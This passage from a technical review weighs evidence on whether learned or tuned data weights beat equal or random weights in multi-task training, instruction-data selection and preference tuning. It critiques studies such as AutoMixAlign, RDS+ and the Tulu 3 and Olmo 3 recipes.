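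Zhou and colleagues do not compare these errors with the error of an equal split, but their figures allow it. Shares cannot exceed one, so if a short run overestimated the best Wikipedia share by 0.85, the true best share was at most 0.15. An equal split, which gives Wikipedia a share of 0.5, would then have missed by between 0.35 and 0.50. That error is much smaller than the ordinary short run's, but much larger than that of the run with matched repetition.

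## Do learned weights on tasks or single examples beat equal or random ones?

Pretraining mixtures assign weights to whole bodies of text, but researchers have also compared learned weights with simple defaults for tasks that one model learns together and for single training examples. Many gains from early papers disappeared when other researchers tuned the default as carefully as the new method. Learned weights still clearly beat the defaults when the tasks were very different, and when most of the available examples had little to do with the target.

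### Adding up task losses

A multi-task model learns several tasks at once and shares most of its parameters between them. The simplest way to train one is to add up the task losses, which gives every task equal weight. This can go wrong if the gradients of two tasks conflict, or if one gradient is so large that it dominates the update. Researchers therefore designed specialised optimisers, most of which compute a separate gradient for each task at every step and then combine them. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another's.

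Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the plain sum of task losses with four specialised optimisers and with random weights, on three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks. They gave every method standard regularisation, which helps keep a model from memorising its training data. No method consistently beat the plain sum, and the optimisers were slow. On CelebA, where the model predicts 40 attributes of celebrity faces, the optimiser PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. With 50 robot tasks, a run took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with three of the optimisers.

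They explain this by saying that the optimisers act as regularisers. Without other regularisation on CelebA, training on the plain sum of losses overfitted sooner than the optimisers did, but stopping it early was enough to match them. Some optimisers can also stop before the summed loss reaches its minimum. MGDA, for example, stops wherever two task gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if one is much longer and the summed loss could still fall. The CelebA comparison used only three runs per method, though, so the overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out small differences.

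Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also found no benefit from specialised optimisers, but their results are less favourable to equal weights. They trained models to translate from English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French from 10 to 90 per cent and trying six learning rates for each share. The best of these 54 models trace a Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where neither language can improve without the other getting worse. The specialised optimisers only found other points on the same curve, which a team could also have reached with fixed weights if it had known which ones to use. In most runs, the optimisers' task weights barely moved during training.

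The choice of weights mattered more with French and Romanian. There were 41 million French sentence pairs and 610,000 Romanian ones, so pooling would have given Romanian 1.5 per cent of the draws. The best models were trained with about 30 per cent Romanian. The specialised optimisers produced nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on new text, probably because they overfitted the Romanian data. In a full-length run, an equal split would use each Romanian pair more than 300 times. As in the *TANDEM* experiments with scarce data, the best mixture lay between pooling and equal shares.

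Xin and colleagues also showed that the choice of learning rates can easily distort these comparisons. They simulated a researcher who tries three widely spaced learning rates and keeps the best, and the result varied six to seven times as much as it did between random seeds. Repeating runs with new seeds therefore can't rule out that a new method did better only because its learning rates happened to suit it. On CelebA, published error rates for MGDA alone range from 8.25 to 10.82 per cent, a wider gap than that between the best and worst methods in any one of the papers they compared.

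### When equal task weights fail

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, suspected that these critiques had relied on problems too easy to show a difference. They began with images of two overlapping handwritten digits. When the model had to classify both digits, or redraw both, the specialised optimisers did no better than equal weights. All but one learned weights close to 0.5.

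The optimiser IMTL shows why. It requires the combined step to make the same angle with every task's gradient. For two tasks with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, this works out as

$$\alpha_1\,\|g_1\| = \alpha_2\,\|g_2\|, \qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2 = 1,$$

so each weight is inversely proportional to the length of the gradient. Two similar tasks have gradients of similar length, and both weights come out near 0.5. If one gradient is four times as long as the other, its task gets a weight of 0.2 and the other gets 0.8.

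Gama and Grassi then made the tasks less alike. When the model had to classify one digit and redraw the other, ten of the fifteen alternatives beat equal weights. They tested eight of the best on two harder problems. One was Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, which they made harder step by step. IMTL had no advantage over equal weights with two tasks, but a gap appeared when they added a third and widened when they raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19. The other was QM9, in which a model predicts 11 properties of small molecules.

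The table shows the average percentage by which each multi-task model did better or worse than separate models trained on one task each.

| Problem | Tasks | Equal weights | Best specialised optimiser | Fixed weights copied from an optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, redraw the other | 2 | −9.0 | −2.1 | −3.3 |
| Street scenes with 19 classes | 3 | −5.3 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Properties of molecules | 11 | −135.7 | −53.6 | −53.7 |

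These gains are large, although picking the best of several optimisers after the fact makes those in the fourth column look larger than they are. On the molecules, two of the eight optimisers failed to train properly and one did worse than equal weights.

The last column supports Xin and colleagues. Gama and Grassi trained a new model with its weights fixed from the start at the values an optimiser had settled on by the end of its run. This kept between 84 and almost 100 per cent of the best optimiser's gain over equal weights, so the benefit came mostly from having unequal weights rather than from changing them during training. However, copied weights were less reliable. On the molecules, one set gave results from about −50 to −95 per cent, and the table shows a set from a different learning rate that worked better.

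To explain when equal weights fail, Gama and Grassi measured the cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the average gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Equal weights fell further behind as the similarity dropped. It averaged about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights were competitive, 0.45 on the harder street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules.

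Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If *k* gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with their average. That is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. The values for the easy two-task problems and for the molecules are therefore about what unrelated tasks would produce, so the measure partly depends on the number of tasks. That number is not the only influence, because the harder street scenes fall below 0.58 and the mixed digit problem had a lower similarity than the easy problems with the same number of tasks. A team that computes this measure for its own data sources should compare it with $1/\sqrt{k}$, not with fixed cut-offs such as 0.7.

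Equal weighting sometimes fails because the losses are on different scales. On Cityscapes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times as large as the loss for estimating depth. Most of the best models in Xin and colleagues' experiments gave object labelling a weight below 0.2, and a weight of 0.09 would make the two losses contribute equally. Measuring depth in different units would change the depth loss, and therefore what "equal weights" means. This problem mostly disappears for sources of SFT data, which all use the same loss on the same kind of tokens, but it returns if a team adds an SFT loss to a DPO loss.

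### Equal groups and worst-group training

Adaptive weights can also be used to improve a model's performance on the group where it does worst. In CelebA, 22,880 of the training images show blond women and 1,387 show blond men. A classifier trained to recognise blond hair can do well on average by learning that men are not blond, but it then fails on most blond men. Worst-group training keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. DoReMi applies a similar principle to pretraining text, and *AutoMixAlign* applies one to preference data.

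Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this method with two ways of giving groups equal shares. One draws examples from every group equally often. The other discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 images. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over five runs.

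| Dataset | Pooled | Equal draws | Cut to equal size | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds (photographs of birds) | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Equal shares beat pooling on every dataset, by about five points on average. Worst-group training has the highest average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, cutting the groups to equal size averages 82.2, compared with 81.3 for worst-group training. In MultiNLI, the misleading cue is a negation word, which appears in only 7 per cent of the sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this rarity explains the exception, but did not test it.

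As in the pretraining comparisons, equal weighting benefits from a test that ignores group size, but it requires group labels. The labels mattered most for choosing which trained model to keep. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, compared with a gap of 11 points between the best and worst training methods.

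### Random selection is a form of pooling

Teams often fine-tune on a small part of the available instruction data. Choosing 10,000 examples from a million amounts to giving each example a weight of one or zero. Dozens of methods score examples by quality, difficulty or relevance and keep those with the highest scores. The usual baseline is a random sample.

Random selection draws from each source in proportion to its size, on average. A random 3,600 of the 60,000 chat, 10,000 coding and 2,000 safety examples used earlier would contain about 3,000, 500 and 100, while equal weights per source would give 1,200 of each. When a random sample beats a selection method, pooling has beaten tuned weights, but this is not evidence for equal weights per source.

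*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods on two pools, one with over a million examples and the other with about 440,000. It fine-tuned two models on 10,000 examples chosen by each method and compared the results with those from five random samples. No method was significantly better than random selection (p-values were 0.30 or more).

Those p-values carry little information. The significance test pooled scores from very different benchmarks, and scores on grade-school mathematics were often twice those on following instructions. Differences of that size hide any effect of the selection method. The average scores are more useful. A method no better or worse than random would score above all five random samples one time in six, and below all five equally often, so we would expect about four of each in the 24 comparisons. The methods scored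 above all five samples 5 times and below all five 10 times.

The results also differ by type of method. Four of the methods score each example's quality separately. They produced nine of the ten results that were worse than every random sample, and one of the five that were better than every random sample. The other two methods aim for a varied selection. They beat every random sample in four of their eight comparisons and did worse than all of them in one. Xia and colleagues then sorted one pool into clusters of similar examples and applied the quality scores within each cluster. For the weakest method, which favours examples that the model predicts poorly, this raised the average score by 3.2 points on one model and 4.9 on the other.

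In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested four selection methods on smaller pools, of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. Across more than 60 configurations, no method beat random sampling consistently across benchmarks. Rankings also changed with the number of examples selected. On one dataset, the method that did best with 5,000 examples did worst with 10,000. When another language model judged the responses, only DEITA, which avoids examples similar to those already selected, always beat random sampling. Selection could also cost more than it saved. Running one method on a dataset of 52,000 examples cost about $111, while training on the entire dataset cost about $16.

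### Selecting from millions of examples

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million, a scale closer to that of deployed models. Their strongest method, RDS+, needs a set of query examples, usually a few dozen to a few hundred from the same distribution as each test.

1. A language model reads every query and every example in the pool. The method turns the model's internal activations into a list of numbers for each text, giving more weight to later words.
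2. It measures the cosine similarity between each query and each example.
3. For each test, an example's score is its similarity to the closest query.
4. The tests take turns. Each one adds its highest-scoring unused example to the selection, until the selection is full.

RDS+ selects examples for each test in turn, so it gives the tests equal weight while learning which examples suit them. Ivison and colleagues also tried averaging the scores over all the tests, but this did worse.

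The table shows average scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and conversation. The researchers selected 326,000 examples from the pool behind Tulu 2, an earlier version of the Tulu 3 recipe, and 939,000 from the pool behind Tulu 3. The scores in the two columns come from different base models.

| Selection | Tulu 2 pool | Tulu 3 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random, pooled | 44.5 | 74.6 |
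| Random, equal per source | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Hardest to predict | 36.6 | not run |
| Moderately hard to predict | 41.3 | not run |
| IFD (instruction-following difficulty) | 35.7 | not run |
| Similarity, NV embedding model | 45.3 | not run |
| Similarity, GTR embedding model | 48.0 | not run |
| Hand-made Tulu mixture | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 76.1 |

This is one of the few studies that include both a pooled random sample and one with equal shares per source. In the Tulu 2 pool, most of which comes from two large collections, the equal sample scored three points higher than the pooled one. That is almost half of RDS+'s lead over the pooled sample. Selection with the NV model beat the pooled sample but lost to the equal one. In the Tulu 3 pool, the two random samples were level.

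RDS+ beat random selection and equal sampling in both pools, as well as the mixtures that the Tulu developers had made by hand. A model trained on the 6 per cent of the Tulu 2 pool that RDS+ selected matched one trained on the whole pool. The scores for random selection are averages over three runs and the others come from single runs, but the 3.4-point lead over equal sampling in the Tulu 2 pool is probably too large to be noise. The 1.4-point lead in the Tulu 3 pool is less certain. RDS+ also uses compute to read the whole pool, and its gains made up for that compute only when it selected roughly 326,000 examples or more.

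Larger pools made several of the other methods worse. When Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for one test at a time, enlarging the pool from 200,000 to the full 5.8 million lowered the average for the hardest-to-predict examples from 34.2 to 30.4. The average for RDS+ rose from 46.4 to 50.5. A selection of 10,000 is the top 5 per cent of the smaller pool but only the top 0.2 per cent of the larger one. If a score predicts usefulness poorly, a more extreme selection includes more examples with scores that are too high. Chen, Murray and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for the pretraining mixture with the best predicted score.

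### Later tests of the same methods

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) later compared RDS+ with other ways of selecting data for a target in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples for each of five tests from a smaller version of the Tulu 2 pool. RDS+ was the best method only on grade-school mathematics, and random samples often matched it as the selections grew. LESS, which takes more compute and selects examples whose gradients resemble those of the queries, was best on three of the five tests. With another pool, LESS lost this advantage, and no method was best throughout.

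These results are compatible with those of Ivison and colleagues, although they look weaker. With the pool of 200,000 examples, RDS+ led pooled random selection by 5.5 points, but more than half of that lead came from AlpacaEval, a conversation test that Nayak and colleagues did not use. Without AlpacaEval, the lead was 2.5 points with this pool and 5 points with the full pool. Random selection was slightly ahead with the smaller pool on TyDiQA, a multilingual test on which Nayak and colleagues also found random samples competitive. RDS+ therefore seems to need a large pool, in which it can find many more relevant examples than a random sample would contain.

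Nayak and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much targeted selection can improve on random sampling. Part of the limit shrinks as more examples are selected, and the rest depends mainly on how far the pool as a whole is from the target. The proof assumes a much simpler loss than a language model's, but the limit fits other evidence. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) uses a validation set to select examples and reports lower test loss than with random selection. The improvement was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset, where a random sample already resembles the target.

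Two other papers report gains for their own new methods. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools and beat its best baseline by about 2 to 3 per cent on one model and typically 1 to 2 per cent on another. The baselines included random selection. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compresses the same kind of internal activations that RDS+ uses. It beat RDS+ by 1.4 and 1.5 points when selecting 70,000 and 100,000 examples from two million, though RDS+ did slightly worse in those tests than training on the full pool. Both papers report their own runs of the competing methods, so the warning of Xin and colleagues about unevenly tuned baselines applies.

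### What the successful methods have in common

Most of the methods that lost to random selection score each example separately, without reference to any target, and keep the highest-scoring ones. This tends to produce narrow selections. IFD, for instance, favoured very short instructions, and those it selected from one of Xia and colleagues' pools averaged 42 tokens.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured this narrowness directly. They used five scores that favour difficult examples to select data from three question-answering datasets. They then clustered each dataset and checked how closely the mix of clusters in each selection matched the mix in the full data. Random samples always matched best, and selections that matched less well produced less accurate models, with rank correlations between mismatch and accuracy of −0.71 to −0.90. These correlations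 overstate the link because they mix selections of different sizes, and larger selections both match the data better and train better models.

Their remedy is to divide the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they want, then take one example from each. This treats the clusters as sources and weights them equally. On the three single-topic datasets, it did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from the varied Tulu 3 mixture, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, lost three and tied one. The average gain was only about 0.7 points, so coverage alone adds little over random sampling. Picking the hardest example in each cluster didn't improve results further.

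The larger gains came from methods that also used information about the target. Xia and colleagues tested LESS without a particular target by giving it 1,000 random examples from the pool as queries, and it scored below all five random samples in three of four comparisons. In experiments by Nayak and colleagues, LESS was one of the strongest methods when its queries came from the actual tests.

Even when examples are selected for a target, they have to cover all of it. Nayak and colleagues kept the gradient comparison of LESS and changed only the rule for picking examples. One version picked examples for each query in turn, as RDS+ does for each test. The other picked the examples with the highest similarity to any query, and it did consistently worse on three of the five tests. The researchers suspect its examples helped with only some of the queries.

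How well learned weights on examples work therefore depends on the queries used to compute them. Ivison and colleagues repeated their selection from the Tulu 3 pool with queries from Arena Hard, a set of user requests, instead of examples from the seven tests. The score on AlpacaEval rose to 84.5, the highest of any selection from that pool. But the average over all seven tests fell to 67.3, more than seven points below that of a random sample, and the score on TyDiQA fell to 49.4, compared with 71.1 for pooled random selection. None of the seven tests measured safety, so the experiments don't show how the selection affected refusals of dangerous requests.

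## Do tuned mixtures beat equal ones in instruction and preference tuning?

In fine-tuning experiments that compare the two directly, tuned mixtures usually score a little higher than equal shares, but the margin is often no larger than one might expect between two runs of the same method. Equal shares failed badly in one preference-tuning experiment, but most of that failure disappeared when the researchers changed the loss and kept the shares equal.

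### Adaptive weights for preference pairs

Corrado and colleagues tested AutoMixAlign on Zephyr-7B, an open model that had already been through SFT. They trained it with DPO on two or three datasets at a time, each of which mainly improves helpfulness, coding or harmlessness. The method first trains a specialist model on each dataset alone and records its loss on every preference pair. It then trains one generalist model on all the datasets. For a pair *z* from source *i*, the generalist's clipped excess loss is

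$$\mathcal{E}_i(\theta; z) = \max\{\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta_i; z),\, 0\},$$

where θ stands for the generalist's parameters and $\theta_i$ for the specialist's. If the specialist has a loss of 0.50 on a pair and the generalist has 0.62, the excess loss is 0.12. Once the generalist's loss reaches 0.50, the excess is zero and the pair stops influencing training. The aim is to make the largest average excess loss as small as possible, so training concentrates on the source where the generalist is furthest behind.

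AutoMixAlign has two rules for shifting the weights. The reweighting rule samples equally from every source and multiplies each source's loss by a weight, which grows faster when the source's excess loss is larger. The resampling rule changes how often each source is sampled. Because a source with a small share appears in few batches, this rule divides each source's excess loss by its current share before each update. Under both rules, one tenth of the total weight is always split equally among the sources, so with three sources no weight can fall below 3.3 per cent. Counting the steps used to train the specialists, the procedure takes twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO.

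The table shows average test scores. One of the baselines trains no generalist at all and simply averages the parameters of the specialists.

| Sources | Before DPO | Pooled | Equal shares | Specialists averaged | Adaptive reweighting | Adaptive resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, code | 36.1 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 31.9 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
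| All three | 39.2 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 51.5 | 54.4 | 53.2 |

With helpfulness and harmlessness data, equal shares score within 0.6 points of the better adaptive rule. With helpfulness and code, both simple mixtures leave the model worse than it was before DPO. With all three sources, the better adaptive rule beats equal shares by 9.4 points and pooling by 3.4 points. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 9.42%" is the gap to equal shares.

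That failure is entirely due to coding. On MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of programming problems, the model trained on equal shares scored 27.7 and 37.8, down from 49.9 and 50.5 before DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it scored almost nine points higher than the pooled model.

Corrado and colleagues point to overfitting as the cause of the drop in coding performance. A shortage of coding data is unlikely to be the cause, since a third of the draws were coding pairs. When they ran the resampling rule without clipping, the generalist's loss on the coding pairs had already dropped below the specialist's by the first saved checkpoint, half an epoch into training. Every checkpoint available from that run had therefore trained on code for too long, and the one they chose scored worse on MBPP than the original model. Sources seem to need different amounts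 of training, so no single stopping point suits them all. Clipping solves this by stopping training on each pair separately.

They also tested clipping and adaptive weights separately on the three sources. Where the table gives two scores, the first is for resampling and the second for reweighting.

| | Ordinary DPO loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 45.0 | 52.1 / 52.6 |
| Adaptive weights | 51.4 / 52.6 | 53.2 / 54.4 |

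Either change alone recovers most of the lost performance. Once the loss is clipped, adaptive weights score only 1.1 to 1.8 points higher than equal shares. Fixing the weights at their averages from an adaptive run scored 50.7 with resampling, worse than equal shares, and 54.1 with reweighting, nearly as good as adapting throughout.

Corrado and colleagues trained only one model per method and setting, so there are no repeated seeds to estimate the noise. The two clipped models with equal shares allow a rough check, because the rules become almost the same procedure when the weights are fixed and equal. Their averages differ by 0.6 points, and their scores on AlpacaEval, a conversation test, differ by 4.2. Tuning's 0.6-point lead with helpfulness and harmlessness data could therefore easily be chance, but the 9.4-point gap with all three sources is much too large to be.

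The reweighting rule had the best average with all three sources, but 4.1 per cent of responses under this rule were toxic on Toxigen, a test for toxic text, compared with 0.1 per cent or less under pooling or equal shares.

Another advantage of adaptive sampling is that it depends less on how a team has divided its data. In an extreme case, ten copies of a small coding set counted as ten tasks. The resampling rule quickly raised the safety set's share, and almost all the model's responses became non-toxic. The reweighting rule kept drawing from all eleven tasks equally often, and the proportion of non-toxic responses never rose above 90 per cent.

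### Fitted weights for supervised fine-tuning

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, choose SFT weights by fitting a formula to small training runs. They assume that the loss on source *i* depends on the amount of data from that source and on a discounted amount from all the others:

$$L_i = C_i\big(N_i + k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i.$$

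*N* is the total number of training tokens and $N_i$ is the number from source *i*. The parameters $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ determine how much data from the other sources contribute, $C_i$ and $\beta_i$ determine how quickly the loss falls, and $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data can remove. Each extra token from a source helps less than the one before, so the formula tends to favour balanced mixtures.

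To estimate the five parameters, the method first trains a model on equal amounts of every source. It then changes one source at a time to a third, a half, twice and three times its original amount. This gives five losses per source and takes 4*k* + 1 runs for *k* sources, or 13 for three. Fitting five parameters to five points leaves no spare data to average out noise. The runs also can't separate $k_i$ from $\alpha_i$ because the other sources stay fixed while one varies, so many pairs of values fit equally well but give different predictions for larger budgets.

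Li and colleagues' method still found good mixtures. They mixed instruction-following, mathematics and coding data for four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. On average, their method's perplexity was 0.66 per cent higher than that of the best of 21 mixtures from a grid search. The abstract describes this as the gap in per-domain loss, but the figure matches the overall perplexities. On single domains, the average gap to the best grid result is about 1.9 per cent. The overall gap grows with the budget, from about 0.3 per cent at 5 million tokens to 1.1 per cent at 200 million, as expected when extrapolating from small runs.

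A mixture can come close to the best one without beating equal shares. The grid moves in steps of one eighth, so it contains no equal three-way split, but the fitted formula suggests that such a split would have done well. With the formula parameters that Li and colleagues list for a 3-billion-parameter model, the best mixture for 200 million tokens is roughly 40 per cent instruction following, 26 per cent mathematics and 34 per cent code. The formula predicts that equal shares would raise the summed loss by only about 0.001, or 0.02 per cent.

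A smaller experiment with a medical chatbot also suggests a flat curve. Although the validation data were purely medical, the method set the mixture at 68 per cent general instructions and 32 per cent medical data. This mixture gave a perplexity of 5.42 and an accuracy of 76.8 per cent, compared with 5.48 and 76.4 per cent for medical data alone. If the curve is roughly quadratic with its minimum at the chosen mixture, an equal split would have raised perplexity by about 0.004.

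#### Reweighting two popular collections

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of equal weighting when they reweighted the SFT data from Tulu 3, treating its six skills as sources. One gave every skill the same number of tokens, and the other gave every skill the same number of examples. For the 70-billion-parameter model, safety data made up 17 per cent of the tokens under the first and 6 per cent under the second.

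| Measure | Model | Pooled | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | Llama 8B | 2.162 | 2.817 | 2.773 | 2.150 |
| | Llama 70B | 2.127 | 2.244 | 2.212 | 2.080 |
| | Qwen 32B | 2.165 | 2.246 | 2.244 | 2.133 |
| Average test score | Llama 8B | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| | Llama 70B | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| | Qwen 32B | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

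Both equal mixtures had worse perplexity than the tuned mixture and pooling on every model. The test scores were much closer. On the two larger models, equal tokens scored only 0.2 and 0.4 points below the tuned mixture and about three points above pooling. On Qwen, equal examples had the highest score.

The perplexities are also hard to reconcile with the weights. For Llama 70B, the tuned mixture was close to the equal-token one. Converting one into the other would mean moving 11 per cent of the tokens, compared with 48 per cent to convert the pooled mixture into the tuned one. Knowledge questions made up about 17 per cent of the tokens in the tuned and equal-token mixtures, yet perplexity on them was 1.77 with tuning and 2.04 with equal tokens. The tuned mixture also did better on code than the equal-token one, despite having less coding data. Such small differences in the weights are unlikely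 to explain these results, so the runs may have differed in some other way, such as which examples they included.

Lower perplexity did not reliably mean higher benchmark scores, either. For Llama 70B, tuning raised the share of data on following precise instructions from 2 to 16 per cent. Perplexity on held-out data of that kind fell, but the IFEval score also fell, from 65.3 to 51.2. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had to repeat examples many times to fill the larger share. The average scores for this model also depend heavily on HumanEval, where the four mixtures range from 44.5 to 71.3. Without that test, the pooled mixture has the highest average.

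They repeated the experiment with Orca, using the four earlier instruction collections it was built from as the sources. The tuned weights did not have the best test average on any of the three models. Averaged over the models, pooling scored 54.7, equal tokens 54.4, equal examples 54.1 and tuning 53.7. On perplexity, equal examples either beat tuning or came within 0.001 of it. Each of the four collections is a mixture of many tasks, so they probably resemble one another more than mathematics resembles safety data. Forecasters gain least from estimating weights when their forecasts are similar, and the same may be true here.

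### A search with one proxy run

Both of these methods need extra training runs for every source. *FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds the weights with a single proxy run. It samples equally from all sources and multiplies each source's loss by a weight. From time to time it adjusts these weights much as DoGE does, raising a source's weight if training on that source also lowers the validation loss. A small penalty discourages very unequal weights.

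In the fine-tuning experiment, Tan and colleagues mixed SFT data from eight domains, including mathematics, code, dialogue and science. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy to search for weights that would give high scores on two mathematics tests, then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with those weights. The model averaged 65.4 on tests of mathematics, coding and science. The next best method, CLIMB, which trains proxies in several rounds and narrows its search each time, scored 59.9. *FastMix*'s search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with 117.4 for CLIMB and 115.9 for RegMix.

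RegMix had only 64 proxy runs here instead of its usual 512, because the researchers did not have the resources to run more at this model size. But 64 is more than twice the 27 runs recommended for eight sources under the *Olmix* rule, so a shortage of runs may not explain RegMix's result. However, Tan and colleagues describe the gain relative to other search methods, not equal shares, so the better search is useful only to a team that already has reason to tune.

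In industrial projects, they found that proxies with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters gave very noisy weights, and that RegMix had the same problem. Penalties that pull the weights together helped little. A strict limit on oversampling, such as three times a source's original size, worked better. In the earlier three-source example, equal shares would far exceed that limit, repeating each safety example twelve times.

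### Cleaning the pairs or changing the shares

A mixture weight applies to a whole source, but the examples within a source vary in quality. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) rated every pair in five open preference datasets, using a reward model to score the responses and a language model to rate the prompts. In four of the datasets, the reward model's scores contradicted the recorded preference in 20 to 30 per cent of the pairs. Removing such pairs from a dataset raised the average over 14 tests by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten comparisons, across five datasets and two models.

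They then built UltraMix, a set of 190,000 pairs drawn from all five datasets. They compared it with TuluDPO, the preference data from Tulu 3, which was the best of the five on its own. UltraMix is 30 per cent smaller but beat TuluDPO on all eight models they trained, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

This might suggest that cleaning matters more than weighting, but the recipe does both:

1. It keeps pairs with good prompts that are not very easy and whose order agrees with the reward model.
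2. It then drops the quarter of each dataset with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. From the one dataset that contains only code, it keeps just the top fifth, so that code does not dominate.
3. It removes duplicate prompts, which leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. It adds 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 more on information seeking and reasoning.

The separate cut-off for code controls how much of the data is code, much as a mixture weight would. The fourth step changes the balance of tasks. The table shows average scores for two models at several stages.

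| Preference data | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO without misordered pairs | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Five datasets, filtered only for misordered pairs | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| UltraMix after step 3 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With added mathematics and code | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Removing misordered pairs from TuluDPO raises the score by about one point. With the same filter, using all five datasets instead of TuluDPO alone lowers the score by about three points, so the choice of sources had a larger effect than this kind of cleaning. After step 3, UltraMix led TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and trailed it on two of the other six models. Much of its final lead came from the added pairs, which make up about a tenth of the data.

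Some of that later gain may come from fitting the data to the tests. Djuhera and colleagues saw that the first version was weak on coding, mathematics and instruction following, and added data to improve these skills. They then evaluated the new versions on the same tests. They also used those tests for the six other models, so the consistent results across models do not remove this concern.

UltraMix is also far from equally weighted, since 81 per cent of its pairs come from TuluDPO. Equal shares would give 80 per cent of the draws to four datasets that did worse on their own. On Llama, the code dataset raised the overall average by less than 0.1 points. Equal shares would also count many prompts twice, because TuluDPO overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback, another of the datasets. Plain averages of forecasts also do poorly when some forecasts are much worse than others or are near-copies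 of each other.

### How open recipes chose their preference data

*Tulu 3* tuned its preference mixture by hand. The team started with 96,911 pairs of responses from other models and 19,444 pairs that included responses from the model they were training. They then tried adding more sources of prompts and kept the mixture with the best average score on their development tests, while also looking for strong results on particular skills. They ran most trials on the 8-billion-parameter model, although they also needed a mixture for the 70-billion-parameter one. This method mainly selects which data to include, so it resembles Elliott and Liao's approach of dropping some forecasts and averaging the rest. It requires estimating far fewer quantities than searching over every possible set of weights.

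*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar process for a later family of open models, starting with a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 prompts. Nine hand-designed mixtures did better than this sample. "Uniform" here appears to mean random draws from the pooled prompts, with a cap on one large source, so the comparison is not evidence against weighting each source equally. Increasing the share of coding prompts lowered the coding scores. Corrado and colleagues also found that coding got worse when they gave code an equal share, so in preference tuning, more data for a skill can make a model worse at it.

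For the final reinforcement learning stage, the same developers mixed filtered data from all domains "roughly equally" and compared this mixture with training on one domain at a time. Training only on precise instructions raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while the mixture did about as well on IFEval without the drop on AlpacaEval. Single-domain runs earned higher rewards during training but didn't do better on the tests. These results support mixing domains, but they don't show whether equal shares are better than unequal ones.

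*Olmo 3* also shows how much depends on how developers construct preference pairs. Further SFT on responses from a strong model lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. When the developers paired the same responses with much weaker ones and trained with DPO, the score rose to 72.9. The 8.4-point difference between the two methods, with no change in the mixture weights, is larger than most of the gains from tuning weights in this section.

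### Averaging reward models

Developers can also combine reward models instead of datasets. They train several reward models separately and score each response by a weighted sum,

$$\bar r(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, r_j(x,y).$$

Weighting separately trained models is the closest that alignment comes to forecast combination. The weights don't affect how the individual models train, so a team can test any weights on one set of held-out preference pairs without retraining.

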